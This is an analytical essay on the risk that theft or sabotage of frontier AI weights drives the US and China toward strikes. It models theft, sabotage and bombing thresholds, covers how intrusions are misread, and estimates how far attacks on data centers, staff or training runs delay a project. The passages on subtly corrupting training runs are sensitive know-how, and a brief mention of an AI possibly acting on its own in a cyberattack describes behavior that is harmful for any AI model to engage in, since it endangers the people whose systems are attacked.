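The size of the stake matters even more than the odds of theft. If each side has only 20 to lose, a strike spares the trailing state a loss of 10 but causes it a loss of 15, so it never strikes. A strike would spare the leader a loss of at most 7 and cause one of 10, so the leader doesn't strike either. The trailing state tries to steal the model unless the chance of success is tiny, and the leader tolerates this. That looks much like relations between the United States and China today.

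Higher stakes shrink the safe range in the middle, which disappears when the stake reaches 68. At a stake of 100, the trailing state prefers a strike to theft when *q* is below about 0.51, and a leader that expects theft has a reason to strike when *q* is above about 0.29. At least one side then has a reason to attack, however secure the weights are. If leaders come to believe that everything depends on AI, that belief may matter more than whether theft is stabilizing.

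The expected loss from a strike is the least certain number in the example. A loss of 15 could represent a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that the trailing state values at −300. If the chance were 10 percent, and against a nuclear power it may well be higher, the expected loss would be 30. That is more than the 25 a strike would save, so the trailing state wouldn't attack however secure the weights were.

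Sabotage gives the trailing state an option between theft and a strike. Suppose it averts 30 percent of the loss but adds a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 38, which is lower than that of a strike at any *q*. The trailing state would steal if *q* were above about 0.37 and sabotage the project otherwise. If sabotage works even moderately well, better security for the weights might therefore lead to more sabotage rather than to bombing.

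A state may not have to choose between theft and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe espionage as the step before sabotage, because spies who know how a project works also know what to target.

Sabotage can spoil later theft. A training run that fails strangely will make the developer look for intruders, and the saboteur may lose the access it uses to copy models. A corrupted model also isn't worth stealing. An intelligence service that is stealing models successfully therefore has good reason not to sabotage them.

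### The fast-follower strategy

The model assumes that China would suffer a heavy loss if America kept its lead. That assumption would be wrong if Chinese leaders chose what Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy and were content to steal the results of American work. He adds that they might doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

A fast follower that bombed American data centers would destroy the source of its own future AI models, a loss that the model leaves out. If that loss is another 10, the total loss from striking rises to 25, which cancels out everything the strike would save. The trailing state then prefers theft if theft has even a 3 percent chance of success.

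The Soviet atomic bomb is a rough precedent for stealing a rival's AI weights. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. The Soviet Union had a strong interest in the American project continuing until there was something worth copying. The United States lost its monopoly years earlier than many of its officials had expected, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union.

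This case is encouraging about both states, but a bomb design stayed useful for much longer than model weights do. The Soviet Union could get a working deterrent by copying one design, whereas China would need to steal again each time a new American model replaced the last.

Fast following also works only while China can tolerate a lag of several months, as it can when AI improves at an ordinary pace. If American AI began to improve itself rapidly, China might conclude that it would never catch up, and it would have much more at stake. If American security also improved greatly at that point, China could no longer rely on stealing weights. Fast following is therefore a good reason to expect restraint now, but a weaker one in a crisis.

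It still seems the best description of China's present behaviour. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale, and nobody has accused China of attacking the data centers that run them.

### What else the leading state could do

In the model, the leading state can only strike or accept the theft. A real state has several other options, most of them less dangerous than bombing a nuclear power.

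A government that expected its best model to leak within months might try to use its lead before losing it, by deploying the model with less testing or putting pressure on its rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that there is a "digital first-strike" incentive because weights can be copied and deploying AGI weapons first could give an irreversible advantage.

Rushing would make Fearon's commitment problem worse. The trailing state would face a faster shift in power and have less time to steal the model or negotiate. So a leader that rushed because it feared theft could provoke an attack that theft would have made unnecessary.

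However, the threat of theft also makes racing less rewarding. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a leader could lose a substantial part of its lead even to operations less ambitious than stealing weights. A country has less reason to spend heavily and accept the risks of racing for a six-month lead if its rival can close most of the gap. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the leader could achieve before the theft. It would rush if a few weeks were enough to gain something permanent, but rushing would gain it little if the benefits came from using AI across the economy for years.

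Theft may also make it harder for the leader to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while its trailing rival is tempted to cut corners to catch up. A leader that isn't sure whether its rival has copied its best model doesn't know how far ahead it is, so it may be afraid to pause.

Tighter chip controls are a more promising response, because a stolen model is worth less to a country that can't run many copies of it. If controls cut the share of the loss that theft undoes from 70 percent to 40 percent, the leader expects to lose only 20*q* to theft. A strike would then prevent a loss of at most 10 but cause a loss of 10, so the leader has no reason to attack.

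Chip controls have the opposite effect on the trailing state because they make theft a poorer substitute for force. Its expected loss from theft becomes 51 − 20*q*, so it prefers a strike if *q* is below 0.55, up from 0.31. The controls may still be worth having, especially while the stake is too low for anyone to consider a strike, but they don't make both sides less likely to strike.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends an approach that avoids this problem. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. In the model, this reduces the stake, because a leader that can cope with a rival having the same AI has less to fear from a theft. Preparing for a theft also threatens the rival much less than trying to stay permanently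 ahead.

Given these alternatives, a leader's strike looks less likely than the 0.57 threshold suggests. It also looks more damaging to the leader. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". If the United States bombed a Chinese data center and China retaliated in kind, the United States would probably lose more computing power. If this pushed the leader's cost above 17.5, it wouldn't strike even if it were certain the theft had succeeded.

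### What the model leaves out

A trailing state can try theft first and strike only if the theft fails. With a stake of 50, it loses 16 if the theft succeeds, including the cost of the attempt, and 41 if the theft fails and it then strikes. If *q* is the probability that the theft succeeds, the expected loss is 41 − 25*q*. This is better than a strike alone whenever *q* is above 0.04, and better than theft alone whenever *q* is below 1.

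This weakens the most comforting result in the table. At a *q* of 0.45, the trailing state would try theft first, but would have a 55 percent chance of failing and turning to force. Easier theft still reduces the danger from the trailing state, but gradually, with no threshold above which the danger disappears. The sequence also assumes that the state learns that the theft has failed while a strike could still make a difference. If its intelligence service kept promising results, the state might wait too long and never strike.

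Thieves can also make several attempts. If each independent attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one of three succeeds. That is enough to take the leader past its threshold for a strike, but the risk from a single attempt is not. If China needed to steal three successive models to keep up, however, and had one attempt at each, its chance of getting all three would be less than 3 percent. An owner who fears a single theft could therefore consider its security weak even if a thief who needs three would consider it strong.

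A stolen model could leak again, to a third country or a terrorist group, and both powers would suffer. The thief therefore has some interest in guarding the model, though perhaps less than the original owner had. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of games about the race to AGI to include risks such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

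The most serious omission is that the two states may disagree about *q*, the chance that theft succeeds. With a stake of 50, no value they agree on gives both a reason to strike. But suppose Chinese intelligence has failed repeatedly and privately puts its chances at 20 percent, while American officials, who have read years of warnings about Chinese hackers, put them at 70 percent. Both states then have a reason to strike, China because it expects theft to fail and the United States because it expects theft to succeed.

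China could remove the American motive by proving that it doesn't have the weights, but it is hard to see how it could prove this. A copy fits on a single disk, and a government would deny having one just as firmly whether or not it did.

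## How an intrusion could be misread and escalate

A state might also attack because it misreads what a rival is doing inside its networks. Suppose an American AI company finds a Chinese intruder on the machines that hold its best model. The intruder may be copying the weights or preparing to ruin the next training run, and someone with administrator access can often do either.

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) bases its general argument on the "security dilemma", the old idea that what a state does to protect itself can frighten others. A country can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but hackers who want to do serious, targeted damage usually have to get into the system well in advance and study it. So even a state that only wants the option of an attack has to break in during peacetime.

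States also break into computers to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the NSA got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned who their past victims were, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they used. The victim can't easily tell that such an intrusion is defensive. Even if it is, the intruder could later decide to attack, and might not need more access to do so. The hackers who wiped computers at Sony and Saudi Aramco needed no more than a defensive spy would.

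Whether intruders want to steal an AI company's model weights or sabotage its work, they first have to steal passwords, map the network and stay hidden. An intruder caught at that stage has done nothing that reveals which one they intended. After that, a thief has to read the weights and send them out of the network, while a saboteur has to change something, such as the training code or the data. An intruder caught sending out terabytes of data is clearly a thief, but may also have left something harmful behind.

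### Discovery and attribution

The danger depends heavily on when the defender finds the intruder. In calm periods, a company can watch the intruder, remove it and repair the damage. But Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point out that states search their networks harder during a crisis, so they are more likely to find intruders when discovery is most dangerous. A defender could discover a years-old break-in during a standoff over Taiwan. Investigators can sometimes establish when the break-in began, which helps because an old intrusion is weaker evidence of an imminent attack.

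The defender then has to work out who is responsible. In 1998, when the United States was close to bombing Iraq, intruders got into the American military's logistics and communications networks. A general on the Joint Staff worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Parts of the government were already preparing a response when investigators found that the culprits were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

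Investigators have become much better at identifying attackers since 1998, but hackers try to mislead them. Buchanan and Cunningham cite Chinese military writings that recommend making an intrusion look like someone else's work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that it is hard to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation. Investigators now also have to consider whether an AI model acted on its own, as they did after July's attack on Hugging Face.

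In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) gave 2,025 Americans descriptions of cyberattacks that varied several details at once, including how certain the attribution was. Respondents were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, but they gave rival countries less benefit of the doubt than allies. American officials who found an unknown intruder near a frontier model would probably suspect China first. They would often be right, but Russia or a criminal gang could exploit that assumption or benefit from it without trying.

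### Judging what the intruder wanted

Buchanan expects leaders to judge an intruder's intent by how much they trust the other country, how important the network is, and how much they fear hacking in general. When the network holds frontier weights, all three now give leaders reason to be suspicious.

However, when hackers break into an AI company, theft is a more natural first guess than preparation for an attack, because model weights are well worth stealing. In February 2024, American agencies announced that a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services, partly because these companies, unlike AI companies, made little sense as targets for ordinary spying.

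That guess could change in a crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways leaders might come to assume the worst. They might fear losing the use of a military system, see the intrusion as confirmation that the rival is hostile, react in anger, or lack the technical knowledge to judge what their specialists have found. The last problem seems especially likely with AI, because the people who understand a training system work for a private company and may not be present when the president decides.

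China couldn't easily clear up the misunderstanding. To reassure Washington, a Chinese diplomat would have to admit to the theft and say that the hackers wanted nothing else. Washington would have little reason to believe this, and even if it did, the hackers could change their plans the next day.

Chinese strategists are aware of the technical overlap. A 2013 book from the Academy of Military Science, quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham, says that pressing a key can turn surveillance into an attack, but it rates the chance of such surveillance causing a crisis or war as "not high". Buchanan and Cunningham found that American officials understood this danger but had grown confident in managing it, while Chinese texts hardly discussed the danger. Their Chinese sources were sparse and are now several years old, but if they are representative, both countries could enter a crisis too sure that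 the other won't misread their spying.

### Failed training runs

Sabotage can be hard to distinguish from accidental failures, which are common in large training runs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A subtle fault in the data or code can also make a model worse without stopping the run.

A developer that has just found an intruder is more likely to mistake an ordinary training failure for sabotage. As an invented example, suppose that 10 percent of training runs fail badly for ordinary reasons, and that sabotage would make a run fail 80 percent of the time. If the developer initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance of sabotage, a failed run should raise that estimate to about 30 percent. But if it has just found an intruder and already puts the chance at 30 percent, the same failure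 should raise it to about 77 percent. A thief who never touched the training code could therefore be blamed for an engineering mistake.

The thief could also break something by accident. Buchanan told Defense One (2017) about Syria's 2012 internet outage, which Edward Snowden said began with a spying operation that went wrong. A thief moving very large files through a busy cluster could cause a similar accident.

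The developer may be inclined to suspect sabotage, because telling investors about Chinese hackers is less embarrassing than telling them about a bug. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that was actually an employee's mistake.

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can investigate a failed run by going back to a copy from before the failure and repeating that part with code and data they have checked. If the fault disappears, they can compare the two versions to find out what changed. This might take days or weeks, but a government loses little by waiting for the answer unless it thinks those weeks are decisive.

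### The response and how the rival reads it

A government that believes China has broken into an AI company can remove the intruder, accuse China publicly, impose sanctions, or damage a Chinese AI project in return. Hendrycks and colleagues place such options on an escalation ladder that goes up to physical strikes.

The risk of escalation also depends on who has to approve a response. Buchanan and Cunningham report that a 2012 directive by President Obama required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences. In practice, officials from almost any department could stop a proposal. A 2018 directive from President Trump gave military commanders more freedom, partly to speed up operations. A faster response helps against an active attacker, but it leaves investigators less time to discover that a teenager or a software bug caused the incident.

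China then has to interpret the response. Suppose American hackers damage a Chinese training run to punish a theft. Chinese leaders may know about the theft and recognise the damage as retaliation. But if their intelligence service has told them little, or another country committed the theft, they will see an unprovoked attack and wonder what comes next. A private diplomatic warning beforehand would reduce this risk, but it would also help China find the American hackers.

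According to Buchanan and Cunningham, in 2020 the United States had a dedicated system for discussing cyber incidents with Russia in a crisis, including a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin. With China it had only a cybercrime hotline and a general defence hotline, neither designed for a military cyber crisis. Generalists would probably have handled the first calls, even though the dispute might depend on details in a server log.

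### When the company knows first

Private companies run the networks that store frontier models, so they will often discover a theft before the government does. An American company can't legally hack back, but it decides how thoroughly to investigate and, in many cases, whether to tell anyone.

OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 break-in to its internal messaging system but did not tell the FBI, according to The New York Times. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but an intelligence agency could have checked that belief against secret information about other attacks.

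A company may not be legally required to report a theft of its model weights. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Under the law, a theft of weights is such an incident only if it results in death or injury, and secret copying by an intelligence service probably wouldn't cause either.

A company that stays silent about a theft can delay a confrontation, since its government can't retaliate for a theft it doesn't know about. But the silence leaves officials with a false picture of the balance between the two countries. If they learn months later that China has had the model all along, they will have to decide quickly how to respond, with fewer logs to examine and less trust in the company. Learning of the theft early would be much safer, because there would still be time to find out what happened.

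The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues interviewed seem to agree. They ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents among AI companies, other industries and government second among AI security priorities, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage.

### Theft and retaliation in AI 2027

The best-known account of how such a crisis might unfold is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). *AI 2027* describes the coming years in detail, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Its main American company is OpenBrain, and the Chinese rival is DeepCent.

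In the story, Chinese leaders expect that they can steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They choose Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms, and steal it in February 2027. An AI agent monitoring network traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The theft shows unmistakable signs of a state operation.

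The president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a well-protected site cut off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent is using the stolen model but advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers, while Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

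In this sequence, the company notices the theft at once and reports it, and everyone knows who did it and why, so nobody mistakes it for sabotage. The crisis grows because the president retaliates and the theft doesn't give China enough to catch up. A real case would probably be less clear, which might make the president more cautious or lead the government to retaliate against the wrong country.

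In the scenario, the leading state plans strikes, but the trailing state might consider them too. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if China were three months behind in a race to superintelligence, it might consider striking American data centers. He adds that this could also be an opportunity for a deal.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence that governments would behave this way. Its authors have also revised its timing several times. In November 2025 they clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July.

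Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then moved their forecasts much earlier. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They relied mostly on estimates by the research group METR, which imply that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by more than the scenario had predicted for that date. They also wrote that if a company trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the weights.

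These revisions concern how fast AI is improving. They make the scenario's technical premise more plausible, but don't show whether a president would respond to a theft with sabotage.

### How states have reacted to cyber operations

So far, states have usually absorbed cyber operations without using force. Buchanan and Cunningham, who take the danger of escalation seriously, acknowledge that studies of past incidents, surveys and simulations have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation. NotPetya, Russian malware released in 2017, reportedly did more than $10 billion in damage, and Western governments responded with accusations, sanctions and indictments. The United States responded to Volt Typhoon by issuing warnings and removing the hackers' malware from hundreds of routers, and it didn't use force even though American officials had concluded that China was preparing for attacks.

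A long record without war doesn't rule out a small risk of one. If 300 serious operations had passed without a war, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 1 percent per operation. A 1 percent risk would be far too high for states that hack each other constantly.

Surveys also suggest that people react less strongly to cyberattacks than to physical ones. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in which Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an online experiment in which 800 participants chose to limit escalation about 43 percent of the time. That result is only modest support for restraint, and the answers seemed to depend on the type of government involved.

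A larger war game tested something closer to a threat to national survival. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams and had each team act as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute. They randomly gave each team a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both, or neither.

Teams that could hack the enemy posed a greater danger than teams that feared being hacked, because overconfidence in their ability encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked didn't create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams sometimes gave lower commanders the authority to launch, or automated the decision, which made an accidental launch more likely.

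If the same pattern applies to AI, the intruding state may be more dangerous than the state that discovers the intrusion. A government with hidden access to its rival's training cluster might overestimate what it could achieve with that access and want to use it before the defenders found it.

### When survival seems to be at stake

The peaceful record covers a period when cyberattacks never threatened a great power's survival and the United States and China had no serious military crisis. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that cyber operations have worked as a pressure valve since the end of the Cold War by giving leaders non-lethal options. They think this effect depends on the situation and could change quickly.

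Public support for retaliation could also change with how people interpret the theft. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports a study by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, which found that people support harsher retaliation as they judge an attack to be more severe, with no clear threshold. Voters might want sanctions if they think of stolen weights as a company's lost property, but they might accept much harsher retaliation if they believe the thief could soon disarm their country.

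How far the record applies depends on why states have held back. If they held back because cyberattacks weren't very harmful, the record is weak evidence of how they would respond to a theft or act of sabotage that leaders think will decide their country's future. If they held back because war would be worse, two nuclear powers still have that reason. Both reasons were probably important, so the record is a good guide to a theft discovered this year, when neither government appears to think that a few months' lead in AI is decisive. It is a much poorer guide to a crisis over Taiwan in which one side finds an intruder in the data centers its military depends on.

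## Whether sabotage or strikes could stop an AI project

An attacker could probably delay a large American or Chinese AI project by weeks or months. Stopping one for good would be much harder, because the owner can copy its models, move its work to other sites and buy more chips. Until 2026 the best evidence came from attacks on nuclear programs, but the war with Iran has since provided evidence from a state's bombing of commercial data centers.

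### Data centers attacked in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones and missiles hit targets in the Gulf states, including data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting did further harm, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

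Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its invasion. Ukraine kept its government running by moving data to cloud servers elsewhere in Europe. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, described the Iranian attacks as apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centers, but the Ukrainian case is at least one earlier example.

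Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back each other up, which works well against a fire or a power cut. Iran knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones at once, so the usual recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Banks, payment services and delivery apps went down.

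In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain facility with cruise missiles, and satellite images showed extensive damage there. By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes on its data centers, AWS said it couldn't restore data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. It gave no date for reopening them, but most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data copied from sites that still worked (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

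Much like those customers, an AI developer that kept copies of its weights in several regions would keep its models but lose the chips, which might be hard to replace. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer that lost a large site might have to take chips away from paying customers to continue its research.

Iran's banks have had similar trouble, and their case shows that backups are much less useful if the attacker can reach them too. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) gives an engineer's account of a June 2025 cyberattack, during an earlier war with Israel. When engineers at Bank Sepah switched to the backup site, they found the same damage there. They restored basic card services in three days from partial offline copies and finished the recovery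 in ten.

In March 2026, a strike hit Bank Sepah's data center in Tehran while the bank was processing military salaries, The Jerusalem Post reported. Iranian media called it an administrative building. Iran responded by threatening banks linked to the United States and Israel, according to ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026).

Iran said it attacked AWS because the American military used its services. The military did run some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, but Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes interrupted it. The effect on investment is clearer. Insurance has become more expensive and harder to get, and as of September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for its planned UAE site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The UAE is considering underground data centers.

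### How much a few sites matter

An attacker could do a lot of damage with a few missiles if a rival kept most of its computing power at a few sites. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, most of them American, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest are SpaceX's Colossus 2, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Together they can draw 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of that total. Their share of all AI computing is smaller, because Epoch AI doesn't track every site.

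These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's main database lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 and ranks New Carlisle first. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Losing New Carlisle would hurt Anthropic far more than it would hurt the United States, and the same is true of Abilene and OpenAI. An attacker targeting one company's project could therefore cause a serious delay with one strike, though a rival American company might then take the lead.

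A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long the national loss would last. It assumes that computing capacity would otherwise double over the next year, that chip factories keep working, and that there is somewhere to install the new chips. It also assumes that the speed of AI research rises with the square root of computing capacity, the same guess used earlier to estimate how fast China could progress after a theft.

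| Share of capacity destroyed | Time to return to the earlier capacity | Research progress lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (about the five largest tracked sites) | 4 months | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.4 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 5 months |

Even the worst case in the table would delay American progress by less than the country's lead of six to nine months. The delays are small because an industry that doubles in a year builds as much new capacity in that year as it had at the start. In a real war they would probably be longer, since shipping and construction would suffer and companies might be afraid to put new chips in big buildings. If the attack also stopped all chip production, a 90 percent loss would set the United States back nearly nine months in the first year, and it would keep falling further behind where it would have been.

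China would take longer to replace what it lost, because Huawei makes so few chips. Destroying Horinger and the few sites like it would badly set back Chinese training, but it would do much less to stop China from using a stolen American model. The earlier example needed only 8,100 H100-equivalents to run about 127 copies, around half a percent of Colossus 2's total. At Colossus 2's efficiency, those chips would draw about 7 megawatts, and equivalent Huawei chips might draw twice that. Small sites are hard to find, which is partly why Epoch AI generally doesn't include American sites below about 100 megawatts in its data.

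A leading state that attacked because it feared theft would therefore have to find and destroy many ordinary-looking buildings. The big, visible sites are the easiest to hit, but a thief could operate without them.

### Power, chip factories, staff and models

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a country builds up its AI industry and how an adversary could hold it back. The model includes AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, each of which takes a different amount of time to replace. A country with plenty of chips can still be short of electricity to run them. The paper doesn't estimate delays, so the figures below are rough judgments.

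| Target | Likely delay to a large project | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply to one site | Days to several months | Generators and spare equipment |
| Advanced chip factories | Little at first, then years | Building and equipping new factories |
| Key staff | Weeks to months | How many colleagues know the same things |
| A model in training | Hours to a few months | A clean saved copy and enough chips elsewhere |
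| A finished model | Almost none | One surviving copy |

Power is the least certain of these. Russia has bombed Ukraine's grid since 2022, and repair crews have often restored supplies within days or weeks. But a large transformer can take two years or more to replace, and a destroyed power plant takes longer. An AI company could rent generators or move its work, while towns on the same grid might be unable to do either. An attack on the grid would therefore look like an attack on civilians, and the target would probably respond to it as one.

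Chip factories are the best target for an attacker that can wait. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes several years to build and equip. But chips already installed would keep working, so destroying factories would do little to stop a project due to finish within months. A Chinese attack on Taiwan's factories would also start the war over Taiwan that both governments fear. China's factories are fewer and less advanced, so losing them would hurt China more than losing any one data center.

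Killing or recruiting staff slows a project most when a few people hold knowledge that nobody has written down. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, and researchers move between competitors, so people elsewhere know much of what any one researcher knows. A small team working in secret on a new method would be more vulnerable.

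A finished model is the hardest target, because one backup on a disk in a safe is enough to restore it. If China had secretly stolen an American model, bombing every American data center would still leave China's copy intact.

A model in training is more exposed, but developers save copies of it as they go. Llama 3's training was interrupted often, yet Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so sabotage that only stops a run may not delay the project much.

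Suppose a strike destroys the site of a 90-day training run on day 60. If the latest saved copy is safe elsewhere, the developer loses only a few hours of training. If the developer then needs two weeks to set up a second site with half as many chips, the remaining 30 days of work will take 60 days, and the model will be 44 days late. Without a saved copy, the developer would have to start over and would finish about five months late or more.

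Subtle sabotage could set a developer back more than a bomb, because the developer might go on training a damaged model without realising it. If it finds the problem six weeks later, it has to return to a copy saved before the damage and repeat those six weeks of training. It may also distrust its other models for a while. But the saboteur can't be sure that the damage will matter, or that tests won't catch it within a day.

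### Training across many sites

If developers train their best models across several sites, an attacker has to hit most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No data center is that large yet; Colossus 2, for example, has about 1.5 million. But the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so developers may not need to spread training across sites.

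Training over long distances is difficult because chips normally exchange results after every step, a small adjustment to the model's weights. Sites hundreds of miles apart can instead train separate copies of the model on different data and combine the changes every few hundred steps. Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. In tests on small models, it cut communication by a factor of 500 without making the results worse.

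Suppose ten equal sites share a training run and a strike destroys one with 30 days left. The other nine can finish in a little over 33 days. If the strike destroys five, the remaining work takes 60 days. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that states could put important projects underground, though this would take years at the scale of today's largest sites.

Spreading a project across ten sites doesn't help much against hackers. All the sites would run the same software, so an intruder who corrupted it could damage them all. Each site would also hold a copy of the weights, giving thieves more places to try. The draft SL5 security standard instead favors sealed buildings with very little data moving between them. A developer can't easily protect its weights from both theft and bombing, and how it balances the two affects which kind of attack is more tempting.

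### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered doing so. The attacks include Allied raids on heavy-water production in occupied Norway, Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor, and attacks on Iraq by Iran, Israel and the United States. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two countries had very different foreign policies.

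All three conditions apply if the United States is the potential attacker and China the target. But the study covers attacks on states that didn't yet have nuclear weapons, so it can't show how much a nuclear arsenal would deter an attack on an AI project.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that attacks on nuclear facilities had worked somewhat better than critics of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq had suggested, though the delays were usually limited.

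That raid destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that hadn't started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it and still had no bomb ten years later. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources to argue that Saddam Hussein hadn't firmly committed to a weapons program before the raid, and that he started a secret one because of it. Dan Reiter had earlier reported that the program grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000. The raid seems to have closed one route to a bomb while making Iraq pursue another much harder. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have been closer to a bomb in 1991 without the raid.

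The United States and China are already investing enormous sums in AI, so an attack would have less room to increase either country's effort. It could still change the purpose of that effort. A government whose data centers had just been bombed would probably give its military priority in using the remaining chips and be reluctant to wait for safety tests.

Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for sabotaging a training run. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while hiding the cause from the operators. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of the resulting delay range from almost nothing to about two years, and Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010. After researchers published the worm's code, Iran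 knew what to look for.

The American debate over whether to attack China's nuclear program shows how easily an attacker can choose the wrong target. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet Union in 1963 about acting against the program, but the Soviets weren't interested. A State Department study the next year argued that an attack would only buy time and wasn't worth the risk. American analysts also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they thought wasn't ready. A strike on the plutonium facilities might not have delayed the test.

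In June 2025 American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites after more than a week of Israeli attacks. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that this had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Eight months later the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. After the June strikes, international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Like that uranium, a finished AI model is the product of years of work and small enough to move or hide, but it can also be copied.

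### Delay and denial

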